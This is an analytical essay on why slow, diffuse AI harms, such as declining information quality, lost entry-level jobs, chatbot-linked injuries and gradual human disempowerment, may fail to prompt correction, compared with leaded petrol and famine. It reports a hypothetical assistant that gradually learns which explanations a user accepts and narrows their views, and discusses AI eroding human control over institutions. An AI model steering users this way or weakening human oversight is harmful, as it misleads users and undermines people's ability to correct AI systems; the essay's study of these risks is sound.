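# Why gradual and diffuse AI harms may fail to trigger societal correction

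## Which AI harms resemble chronic pollution

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people suddenly and visibly, as a boiler explosion does, or gradually over decades, as leaded petrol did. Both examples come from Third Bit's *Cognitive Pollution Revisited*, a 2026 blog essay on what engineers learn to count as harm. In the best-known boiler explosion, on 20 March 1905 (City of Brockton, 2018), a boiler tore through the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the floors collapsed and burned with workers underneath. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives the toll as 58 dead and 117 injured on its *Engineering History* page. Massachusetts set up a five-man board, which published boiler laws in 1908. ASME's own code followed in 1915, and most US states later wrote it into law.

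Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, reported that Algeria, the last country to use it, ran out in July 2021, nearly a hundred years after doctors first warned that it was toxic. Many major powers, including the United States, China and India, had stopped using it by 2002. No single tank of fuel injured a child in a way that a parent could have identified. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, a review of toxins with no apparent safe dose, dates the first convincing evidence of lost IQ at fairly low lead levels to 1979.

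An estimate of the total damage took even longer. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of the US population of 2015 by an average of 2.6 points per person, or about 824 million points in total. They used blood tests from 11,616 American children between 1976 and 2016, inferred blood lead levels for earlier years from petrol consumption, and applied a known relation between blood lead and IQ. The estimate covers lead from every source, though petrol was the main one from the 1940s to the late 1980s.

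A sudden harm with an obvious cause can also go uncorrected for a long time. Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century, and ASME notes that all but one or two of the explosions drew little attention beyond the towns where they happened. But once Massachusetts decided to act, nobody needed a statistical analysis to show that the boiler had killed the workers.

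Some AI harms may be of the petrol kind. If they are, will anything short of a disaster get societies to correct them?

### Terms

*Chronic harm* comes from long exposure, each part of which seems too small to matter. *Diffuse harm* is spread over many people and many sources, so that no one victim or culprit stands out. The two often occur together, but not always. A miner with dust-scarred lungs, for example, has a chronic injury and an obvious employer to blame. Diffuse harm is easy to underestimate because doctors and courts look at one person at a time. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that an effect researchers call "clinically insignificant" in a single child can add up to a substantial burden across a population. Lead is a good example, since a loss of 2.6 IQ points is within the range by which one child's score can vary between two sittings of the test.

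Liability depends on *attribution*, which means establishing that a given source caused a given harm. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders to a transaction an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can charge an externality to the responsible actor without first tracing it to one. In its example, an AI agent places a harmful order with a supplier. Five things contributed: the supplier's web page, the search step that fetched the page, the model that acted on it, the person who let the agent spend money, and the review process that let it do so again. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, a legal analysis of AI and European law, finds the same problem on a larger scale, among the people inside an organisation that uses AI and among the many organisations that use similar systems at once.

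The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, adds that the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. It concludes that COVID-19, which had killed more than two million people by then, does not meet the definition because it came on slowly, spread everywhere and did not surprise experts. By the same criteria, a slow decline in the reliability of what people read would not qualify either.

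*Societal correction* is a change in law, institutions, markets or habits that measurably reduces a harm. A parliamentary hearing, a company pledge or an unenforced statute does not count until the harm measurably falls.

### Three tests, and the question of reversibility

An AI harm resembles the harm from leaded petrol if it accumulates, is hard to attribute, and produces no single, salient disaster.

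To pass the accumulation test, a harm needs a named outcome that gets worse with exposure. Heavy use alone is not enough, because many things build up without hurting anyone. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. They also stress that repeated use can equally help someone learn or cope.

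This distinction builds on an earlier one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) between "decisive" catastrophes, which are single overwhelming events, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment, which excludes gradual ones. The tests here apply to harms of any scale, including those that threaten nobody's survival.

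Reversibility affects how much harm a delayed response causes, though not whether the harm resembles pollution. Ten years of delay adds ten years of harm if the harm stops when its cause does, but if each year of exposure leaves a lasting injury, people continue to suffer after the cause is gone. McFarland and colleagues note that the deficits caused by lead largely persist through life, and they project that about 43% of Americans alive in 2030 will have had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in early childhood. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) uses atmospheric carbon, which persists for centuries, as its model of irreversible damage.

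### Six AI harms

The entries below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by a notch.

| Harm | Does it accumulate? | Is it hard to attribute? | Does it lack a single salient disaster? | Can societies reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Mostly no; separate incidents | Partly; the break-in is plain, the attacker and AI's share in it often are not | No | Mostly; stolen data stays stolen |
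| Data-centre burdens on neighbours | Yes | Partly; the site has an owner, its share of a bill or a water shortage is arguable | Yes, though the building is visible | Largely |
| Injury to individual chatbot users | Often, over many conversations | Yes as to cause, no as to victim | No; one death can make news | Not for deaths; partly for dependence |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; lost early experience is hard to make up |
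| Decline in information quality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Loss of human influence over institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

Cyberattacks are the AI harm most like a boiler explosion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, describes AI-written malware that could cripple a country's financial system. A government would learn of such an attack within hours. AI-assisted petty fraud would be closer to chronic pollution, because the harm is spread over millions of small losses.

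Data centres partly resemble chronic pollution. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports that the industry's demand for energy, water and rare-earth elements can put significant stress on communities, but that beyond individual case studies researchers have difficulty attributing the harm to AI or to particular firms. Unlike people breathing lead, however, people who live near a data centre can see the building, find out who owns it and vote against the next one.

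The decline of information quality passes all three tests. Grey and Segerie attribute it to decisions that each make sense individually: a newsroom short of money lets AI write some of its copy, a platform filters posts by algorithm, a laboratory uses AI to publish faster. Each deployment does little harm to shared knowledge, but together they may leave people unable to check what they read without more effort than they are willing to make. Georgetown Law's *Generative AI's Other Environmental Problem* describes an experiment that provides small-scale evidence of a gap between individual and collective effects. Short stories that people wrote with AI were individually more creative but less varied as a group.

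Economists and risk experts both see the diffuse spread of misinformation as an obstacle to remedying it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists misinformation among the costs that AI firms do not bear, and finds it too diffuse to price easily. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, said that pollution of the information ecosystem is older than AI but that AI has greatly increased it. The participant described it as difficult to tackle because it spreads systematically and people disagree about what is true.

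The tests show what kind of harm AI would cause if it lowered information quality, and so how hard that harm would be to notice. None of this proves that AI has lowered it.

Loss of human influence over institutions also resembles chronic pollution, but it is harder to reverse. Smuha describes a modest, present-day version in which courts and welfare offices adopt AI systems that only advise. Officials with a backlog of cases and no way to judge the advice may end up passing it through, which weakens accountability for everyone, including people who never go to court. Across the economy, culture and the state, this process becomes *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation step by step. Grey and Segerie expect concentrated control of AI infrastructure to be nearly impossible to undo. That is a strong forecast, but it is worth taking seriously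 because the institutions losing influence are the ones that would have to correct the problem.

### Chatbot injuries and lost jobs

Injuries to chatbot users only partly resemble those from chronic pollution. The worst of them, psychosis and suicide, have identifiable victims and often a written record of what the system produced. In that respect they are much easier to investigate than a smoker's cancer, which no one can trace to a particular cigarette. Causation is harder to establish. Li and colleagues observe that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. The order of events does not settle which explanation is right. Some studies of AI companions even report short-term relief from loneliness, but an average across users can hide a small group who get worse.

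A death connected with a chatbot can attract attention as a boiler explosion does, but its cause can still be hard to prove, as with harm from leaded petrol. Milder and far more common effects, such as growing reliance on chatbots or a narrowing of views, attract neither news coverage nor investigation. Companies could well fix the replies that end up in news reports and leave the slow effects alone.

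Job loss is difficult for the opposite reason. Its victims are hard to identify, because a graduate cannot know which vacancy a firm would have advertised if it had not bought an AI system. But governments regularly count jobs by age and occupation. DeLeo and colleagues note that *indicators*, statistics that document a change in a problem, can force an issue onto the political agenda much as a disaster would if they accumulate fast enough. This happened with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. A steep fall in entry-level hiring might have the same effect, although the job statistics would not show whether the cause was AI or something else, such as interest rates or outsourcing.

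Information quality has no comparable official data series. Smuha concedes that AI's effects on society are harder to monitor than an oil spill or dirty air because they are less tangible. But she thinks even an abstract interest such as the rule of law can be broken into parts and scored, as international indexes already do.

### Earlier comparisons with pollutants

Writers have compared AI with pollutants since at least 2018, and the choice of substance usually follows from the point they want to make.

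Comparisons of AI harms to pollution in general are mostly about who can complain. Marjanovic, Cecez-Kecmanovic and Vidgen (2018) coined theQterm in the title of *Algorithmic pollution* to describe the unintended social damage from automated decisions in welfare, health care and education. A 2021 article, also called *Algorithmic pollution*, argues that the word is not a metaphor and redefines the harm. Smuha was concerned with legal remedies. People often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, find the harm too small to justify a lawsuit, or have consented to it in exchange for a personal benefit. European environmental law addresses this problem by letting members of the public demand information and challenge decisions without proving a personal injury, and Smuha wants the public to have similar rights regarding AI.

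In *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, Thomas and Bartolo (2022) presented Smuha's argument to general readers. They begin with Bill Baine, who went months without unemployment benefits because identity-checking software failed to recognise his face. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the software was introduced, and nobody knows how many of those who stopped receiving them were fraudsters and how many were people like Baine. Thomas and Bartolo compare AI harms to pollution from a refinery, whose separate releases may each do little, to argue against the Western habit of picturing harm as one act against one person at one moment.

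Some commentators compare AI to asbestos because both can be hard to remove. The Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019) quotes the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain telling a medical conference that AI turns up everywhere without anyone having explicitly installed it, and that its bad effects may emerge when it is already too hard to remove. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (2020), Zittrain added that it spreads because it seems to work so well. In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow made the same comparison for AI-written software, arguing that companies treat it as an asset to accumulate when it is a liability they will have to maintain.

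*AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, a 2026 Just Security essay, compares AI to plastics, a useful material that became impossible to avoid before anyone had decided where it was worth using. That makes the analogy closer to asbestos than to smog. The essay reports that almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI, and infers that consumer choice will not replace regulation.

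*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, also from 2026, is about measurement and who controls it. Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are long-lasting compounds found in raincoats and food packaging. Toxicologists at DuPont linked them to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence. For AI, the essay gives the example of software that ranks certain job candidates a little lower every time, which is far harder to see than an outright rejection. It also discusses how regulators of chemicals and radiation have disagreed for decades over whether harm rises in proportion from the first dose or only above some threshold. Estimates of the same risk can differ by orders of magnitude depending on which they assume. The author grants that this way of assessing risk fits AI awkwardly, since a small tweak can change a model's safety, but expects the same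 dispute over whose assumptions become the default.

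## Theories of why diffuse harms escape correction

For a society to correct a harm through law, someone has to notice the harm and work out its cause, the people affected have to organise, the issue has to reach the political agenda, a legislature has to pass a law, and an agency has to enforce it. Markets and habits sometimes correct a harm without a law, but people still have to notice it and usually have to know its cause. If each of the six steps had an independent 70% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 12% of the time. The real odds may be better because societies can retry failed steps, but a harm can still easily go uncorrected even when each step has a reasonable chance of success.

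### Noticing

Suppose a measure of quality, such as the accuracy of what people read, starts at 100 and falls by 1% a year. It also moves up and down for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The underlying fall from one year to the next is about 1 point, but the noise in the comparison is about 7 points because both figures are noisy (5 × √2 ≈ 7.1). Quality will appear to have improved in about 44% of year-to-year comparisons. Over twenty years the underlying fall is 18 points, and comparing the start with the end will show a decline more than 99% of the time.

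The two comparisons differ only in their starting point. People who habitually judge the present against recent experience have a *shifting baseline*, and they can live through the entire decline while finding each year much like the last. Experimenters have tested how well people notice slow change, but in this example even a perfectly attentive observer who remembered only the past year would learn almost nothing about the decline.

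Keeping records helps people detect a gradual trend, but it can take years. A statistician who fitted a straight line to the yearly figures would need about eleven of them before the slope was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously. If information quality started to fall in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and behaved like this invented measure, annual records started that year would reveal the trend in about 2032. More frequent measurement would shorten the wait only if the noise averaged out within each year.

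People may also notice a lesser harm before a more serious one from the same source. *The Air Pollution Problem*, a 1960 American appraisal, reported that nuisance and property damage had alerted more people to dirty air than vague fears of chronic disease had. Clumsy machine-written text might be the AI equivalent of that nuisance. Readers notice it and complain, but they cannot tell whether a well-written article is less reliable than it would have been ten years earlier.

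### Attribution

Suppose that a disease strikes 1,000 in every million people who have not had some exposure, and 1,200 in every million who have. The relative risk, RR, is 1.2. Among the exposed, 200 of the 1,200 cases would not have happened otherwise, so a patient picked at random has a 200 in 1,200 chance, or about 17%, of owing the illness to the exposure. More generally, if the unexposed rate is *r*, the exposed rate is RR × *r* and the excess is (RR − 1) × *r*. Dividing the excess by the exposed rate gives the *probability of causation*:

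(RR − 1) / RR

In an ordinary civil case in the United States or Britain, a claimant has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the injury. If statistics are the only evidence, this means showing that the exposure more than doubled the risk. Suppose pollution raises the number of people with a disease from 1,000 to 1,200. All 1,200 patients would lose, and the polluter would pay nothing for the 200 illnesses it caused. The rule can also make a polluter pay for illnesses it didn't cause. If the pollution had raised the number to 2,500, all 2,500 patients could win, although it caused only 1,500 of the cases.

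The formula can understate an exposure's role if the exposure brings forward illnesses that people would have developed later anyway. Evidence about one patient's history can also raise or lower the odds that the exposure caused that patient's illness. A court could also award each patient a sixth of the damages. A low relative risk does not prevent legislation, because a regulator or tax authority needs to know only that there are 200 extra cases, not which patients they are.

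But regulators do need convincing evidence about the population, which can also take a long time to gather. In November 1958 the US Public Health Service sponsored a national conference on air pollution. *The Air Pollution Problem* records that participants considered the evidence for chronic health effects largely circumstantial and wanted much more research.

Having many sources makes attribution even harder. If a hundred firms contributed equally to the exposure in the example, the chance that a particular firm caused a particular patient's illness would be 1 in 600. For some AI harms, this chance cannot be calculated. Researchers can, in principle, compare people who use chatbots heavily with people who do not. But *ambient exposure* reaches people through institutions and media whether or not they use AI. If everyone reads the same news and deals with the same welfare office, there is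 no unexposed group, so researchers cannot estimate the relative risk that the formula requires.

### Organising

Suppose next that everyone knows who is responsible. A firm makes $60 million from a practice that costs ten million people $10 each. The victims lose $100 million in total, so society is $40 million worse off. If a $20 million campaign would end the practice, each victim could pay $2 to avoid losing $10.

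Suppose a practice earns a firm $60 million and costs 10 million people $10 each, and a campaign to end it asks each victim for $2. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why the victims probably won't contribute. Someone who pays nothing still gets the $10 if the campaign succeeds, and no single $2 will decide whether it does. If one victim in a hundred contributed, the campaign would raise $200,000, while the firm would have reason to spend up to $60 million defending the practice. Most victims would not find out about the practice, since many people value the hour it would take to read up on it at more than $10.

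Olson argues in *collective action* (2008), his dictionary entry on the theory, that the difficulty of acting collectively depends on the size of the group. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Olson cites consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed as groups with an obvious common interest but no organisation that most of them belong to.

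Olson argues that collective action can be possible if a group either is small or has *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. For example, trade unions have often made membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations in several countries deduct their dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives. Econlib stresses that Olson thought organisers would have to give people a reason to pay, not that collective action would fail. In what Olson called the by-product theory, a group sells its members something they want and uses the profit to lobby.

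Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so they meet the small-numbers condition. The people who might suffer from a decline in information quality meet neither condition, because they are many and have no common workplace or cooperative that could deduct their dues.

The people harmed may also be contributing to the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the example of drivers who could each pay a bit extra for a cleaner car. They would all benefit from cleaner air, but they would also have to pay for it. A journalist who saves an hour by letting AI draft an article is in a similar position, because the journalist also reads articles that others may have drafted this way. That makes AI a harder case than the $60 million firm, because restricting the practice would take something away from the people it harms.

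Olson's theory explains action on financial interests better than action on moral causes. Many people donate to environmental groups and receive little more than a newsletter in return, and millions vote although a single vote almost never decides an election. A politician can also organise on the victims' behalf by promising to end the harmful practice, without requiring time or money from each voter, but must first get voters' attention.

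### Reaching the political agenda

Governments know about far more problems than they can deal with. The political scientist John Kingdon described three largely separate streams of activity. In DeLeo and colleagues' summary, the problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream contains proposed solutions, and the politics stream covers party control, interest groups and the national mood. A window for change opens when the streams come together. Information about problems comes from statistical indicators, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events. Kingdon thought that indicators and feedback were often not enough, and that problems "need a little push".

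The issue of declining information quality could stall in the problem, policy or politics stream. It has no official indicator, experts have not agreed on a remedy, and the people who would benefit from one are not organised. The lack of an agreed remedy may be particularly damaging, because officials gain little from publicising a problem they cannot solve.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event makes Kingdon's "push" specific enough to study. It requires that the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time. This matters because officials who learn of a problem first can decide how to present it. DeLeo and colleagues cite Donald Trump, who reportedly knew early on how serious COVID-19 was and played it down. Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will attract lasting attention. Suddenness alone does not guarantee a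 policy response. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the highly visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, while the intangible effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident produced less concrete results in a debate that was already polarised.

Slow indicators can also prompt governments to act. Avian influenza never infected more than 120 people a year in the outbreak that began in 2003, but DeLeo and colleagues report that it led US policymakers to change how they organised for health emergencies and to revisit liability law for vaccines. This is evidence against the view that only disasters prompt action, but it is weaker evidence about slow harms because officials feared a sudden pandemic. To prompt a similar response, a decline in information quality would have to frighten people either in itself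 or as a sign of something worse.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays the same for long periods and then changes abruptly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes the mechanism. Established institutions control which issues get attention, and they protect politicians from people who want to raise others. Those people can try to change how a problem is seen, or take it to a court, committee or agency that has not dealt with it before. Attention builds until it passes a tipping point, and a new agenda replaces the old one. If this is right, governments will not respond to a slow harm in proportion as it grows, and may do nothing for twenty years and then a great deal in two. Attention can also build through many small signals, so a slow harm may prompt action without a disaster.

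Getting attention is no guarantee of keeping it. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages:

1. The problem exists, often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
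4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem enters a long twilight, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs's example for the third stage is smog, much of which came from cars that millions of Americans did not want to give up. In problems that go through the cycle, a minority usually suffers much more than everyone else, the suffering usually comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is usually not exciting in itself. A harm that falls lightly on everybody has no such suffering minority, but Downs's reasoning still applies because it depends on most people not suffering enough to keep their minds on the problem.

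### Why officials leave slow threats alone

Downs and Olson were mainly interested in the public, while Boin and colleagues look more closely at officials who know about a threat and do too little. They define a *creeping crisis* as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Smaller events foreshadow it, political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities do not address it adequately. Their examples include antibiotic resistance, the accumulation of personal data by companies and governments, and the effects of social media on news and disinformation. They exclude long-standing problems such as poverty and congested roads, because a creeping crisis is new and uncertain, and could still alarm a whole society.

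In their examples, attention often comes from one person's death rather than from the number of victims. American politicians said little about AIDS for years, until the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned about organised crime, but politicians called for a comprehensive response only after a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum in Amsterdam in September 2019.

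Boin and colleagues suggest several reasons for inaction on creeping crises. The most ordinary is that no one is responsible for the problem. Risk managers handle dangers that everyone has agreed on, and crisis managers handle emergencies, but a creeping crisis is not yet either. An agency that treats a symptom can also make the underlying problem easier to ignore. An AI company could do the same by fixing only the chatbot replies that make the news.

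Fear of blame can also discourage politicians from declaring a creeping crisis. If they declare one, people may ask why nobody acted sooner, and they may expect the trouble to surface only after someone else takes office. DeLeo and colleagues observe that officials can attribute a sudden event to chance and say nobody could have foreseen it. That excuse is much less convincing after years of warnings.

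Sometimes a society knows about a threat and decides to live with it because many people depend on what causes it, such as cheap antibiotics, cars and services that run on personal data. Acting early can also be a mistake, since some threats go away by themselves and a drastic remedy may do more damage than the problem. Reluctance to act on weak evidence is therefore not always a failure, including when researchers suspect AI harms but have not measured them.

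Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021) write in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* that modern systems such as power grids and financial models are so complex that their operators may not see small faults developing. That seems plausible for AI systems as well.

The concept of a creeping crisis has a weakness as an explanation, because its definition already includes an inadequate response by authorities. The case studies can therefore show how officials came to neglect a threat, but not how often they neglect slow threats in general. To measure that, researchers would have to list slow threats without knowing how they turned out, then count the ones that governments dealt with.

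### Enacting and enforcing a law

An issue can dominate the agenda without producing a law. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this partly to advocates who flood the debate with their own version of the problem to crowd out their opponents'. When a law does pass, it may do little more than increase funding for existing programmes.

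A law that follows a disaster can even make things worse. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not reveal a need to reorganise American emergency management. Congress still moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues that the resulting emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to cope with natural disasters. Similarly, a government that regulated AI in the month after a major cyberattack might write a law about cyberattacks and conclude that AI needed no further regulation.

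Enforcement begins about when Downs expects the public to lose interest. The firms that must comply will still be following the issue, for the reasons Olson gave. But Downs also noted that programmes created at the height of concern usually outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, including defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. In housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, activity was about the same before and after.

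Peters and Hogwood could not make the comparison for the environment, because its peak came in the last decade of the data. New organisations are also an imperfect measure of whether a harm fell. Still, the finding makes Downs's cycle look less bleak, because a short burst of public concern can leave behind an agency that keeps working after most people stop paying attention. Opinion polls from the decade after 1970 are also encouraging. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that support for environmental protection had lasted, even though pollution had largely disappeared from people's lists of the biggest problems.

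### Famine and chronic hunger

Hunger is a good test of these theories because one country can have both sudden famine and slow, chronic undernourishment under the same constitution, press and electorate. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in 1999 that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. According to a press article reposted by Kituuka (2010), Sen's explanation is that democratic governments have to win elections and face public criticism. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze have contrasted this success with the persistence of ordinary undernourishment. India's last sizeable famine was in 1943, four years before independence, but according to India Together, endemic hunger continued to affect hundreds of millions of Indians.

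The contrast between famine and chronic hunger fits the theories about attention well. A famine is a crisis that journalists can report and opposition parties can blame on the government, whereas a child who remains somewhat underfed from one year to the next is not news. The contrast fits Olson's theory less well. Chronic hunger harms each victim far more than a $10 loss would, so its victims have strong reason to care, and they have enough votes to matter. The poor do have few selective incentives to organise, as Olson could reply, but people threatened by famine are usually poor too. The two cases seem to differ less in the victims' ability to organise than in whether everyone else is paying attention.

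Harms can also go uncorrected after they have been noticed. Indian governments have known about chronic hunger for decades, and it has been a standing condition rather than a gradual decline that a shifting baseline could hide. Drèze (2004), in *Democracy and Right to Food*, describes the right to food as nowhere near realisation in India, partly because it does not translate easily into specific entitlements and responsibilities. Making it fully enforceable in court is difficult, but Drèze sees openings in legal action, democratic practice and changing how the public perceives hunger.

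A rival explanation is that preventing famine is cheaper than ending chronic hunger. In his 1990 lecture *Public Action to Remedy Hunger*, Sen argues that modest public works can restore the incomes of the affected occupations and avert mass starvation at very small cost to the budget. Ending chronic hunger means ensuring that a large part of the population can afford enough food year after year. A government that cared equally about both might still manage only to prevent famine. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of visibility from that of cost. The same difficulty will arise with AI, because patching a security hole after an attack costs much less than changing how newsrooms, schools and welfare offices use AI.

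Democracy's record against famine also depends on what counts as a famine. The article reposted by Kituuka describes families in drought-hit Rajasthan and Orissa eating bark and grass, and says that thousands may have died. If those deaths don't count because they were scattered and came on top of existing hunger, then part of democracy's success is due to how famine is defined. The deaths would also show how a sudden harm can go unnoticed among chronic ones.

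### What would count against the theories

Country after country gave up leaded petrol, which makes it hard to defend the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that societies never correct a slow and diffuse harm without a disaster. A weaker version is that societies correct such harms later than sudden ones. That would be false if slow and sudden harms of similar size, with similarly expensive remedies, took about as long to correct. The long delay in ending leaded petrol sales supports the weaker version.

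Olson's theory would be hard to defend if large groups regularly organised and won without selective incentives, a rich patron or a politician acting for them. Kingdon's is harder to refute, because an analyst can nearly always find an open policy window after a law has passed. A fair test would require naming the windows in advance, but Birkland's caution about *potential* focusing events suggests that nobody can do this reliably. For AI, a good counterexample would be a government that acted on published figures about information quality or entry-level hiring before any scandal, and produced a measurable improvement.

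Finding a fair set of cases would be difficult. Historians can study only the slow harms that somebody eventually noticed, which makes correction look easier than it is. But slow problems that an agency fixed early and quietly are mostly missing from the record too, because few people write books about them.

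## Gradual disempowerment: when the means of correction weaken too

Each of the six steps from noticing a harm to enforcing a law against it depends on people having some influence over their institutions. Smog damaged people's lungs, but parliaments could still pass laws against it. If AI reduced people's influence over their institutions, they would become less able to correct the harm as it grew.

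If a society could retry every year with the earlier chance of success of about 12%, the harm would have only about an 8% chance of outlasting twenty attempts. But if the means of correction weakened, so that the chance of success shrank by a tenth each year, there would be about a 30% chance that correction never came, however long people kept trying.

### Six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that AI could have this effect in *Gradual disempowerment*, which they posted in January 2025 and presented that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They call a system such as an economy or a state *aligned* when it broadly produces what people want. (AI researchers more often use the word for an AI system that does what its developers or users intend.) They make six claims:

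1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
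4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, humans will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

None of this requires an AI that wants power, or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

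The second claim is the most original. Votes and purchases give people *explicit* control over institutions. People also have *implicit* control because institutions depend on them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated enough to earn. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. In Petrograd in 1917, the garrison mutinied after officers ordered it to fire on crowds, and the Tsar abdicated within days.

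Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also makes its importance hard to test. Many countries treat pensioners and disabled people decently although they do little paid work, which suggests that decent treatment doesn't depend only on being economically useful. But those people have votes and working relatives, and a working majority pays for their support, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

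The drift in the third and fourth claims could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, points out that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects values that people working alone would not have chosen, important work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs.

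### From lost wages to lost leverage

Suppose a country has a national income of 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to companies as profit. If the state taxes both at 30%, it raises 30, of which 18 comes from wages. A general strike would cut off that 18 and most of the tax on profits too.

Now suppose AI takes over nearly all the work. National income triples to 300, but wages fall to 15. The state's revenue triples to 90, but only 4.5 of that comes from wages. A general strike would cost the government a twentieth of its revenue, because the machines would keep running.

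The government spends 30 on public services, as before, and shares the other 60 among its citizens. Workers used to have 42 to spend after tax. They now have 10.5 from wages and 60 from the state, so they are 68% better off. But they are also more dependent on the government, because about 85% of their income comes from redistribution that it could reverse, and they can no longer put pressure on it by refusing to work.

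People can lose influence over their government while almost every statistic it publishes improves. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence while their lives may get better, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their own needs. Growth and good services can mask relative disempowerment. A voter who is richer than last year and waits less time to see a doctor has little reason to ask whether the government could now ignore a strike.

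It is also debatable whether relative disempowerment is bad in itself. English landowners lost much of their relative power after the Industrial Revolution, and most people are glad they did. But they lost it to other human beings, and the law continued to protect their property. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, argues that people could remain numerous and prosperous while losing influence over where civilisation is heading, but that the loss is permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring that influence. The citizens in the example can still vote, so they have not reached that point. The analysis uses a number between 0 and 1 as shorthand for human influence, which has no established measure.

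The closest thing to evidence comes from *rentier states*, whose governments live on oil or mineral income instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a comparison, and so does *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI (tokens are the small units of text that language models process). *Position* lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries whose governments have less reason to look after their people, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state provides free schooling and health care. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty, because their citizens are fairly well off but cannot vote out the monarchs who rule them.

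Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's windfall if they are in place first, which fits the advice in *Position* to pass AI taxes before governments lose the incentive to do so. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its people.

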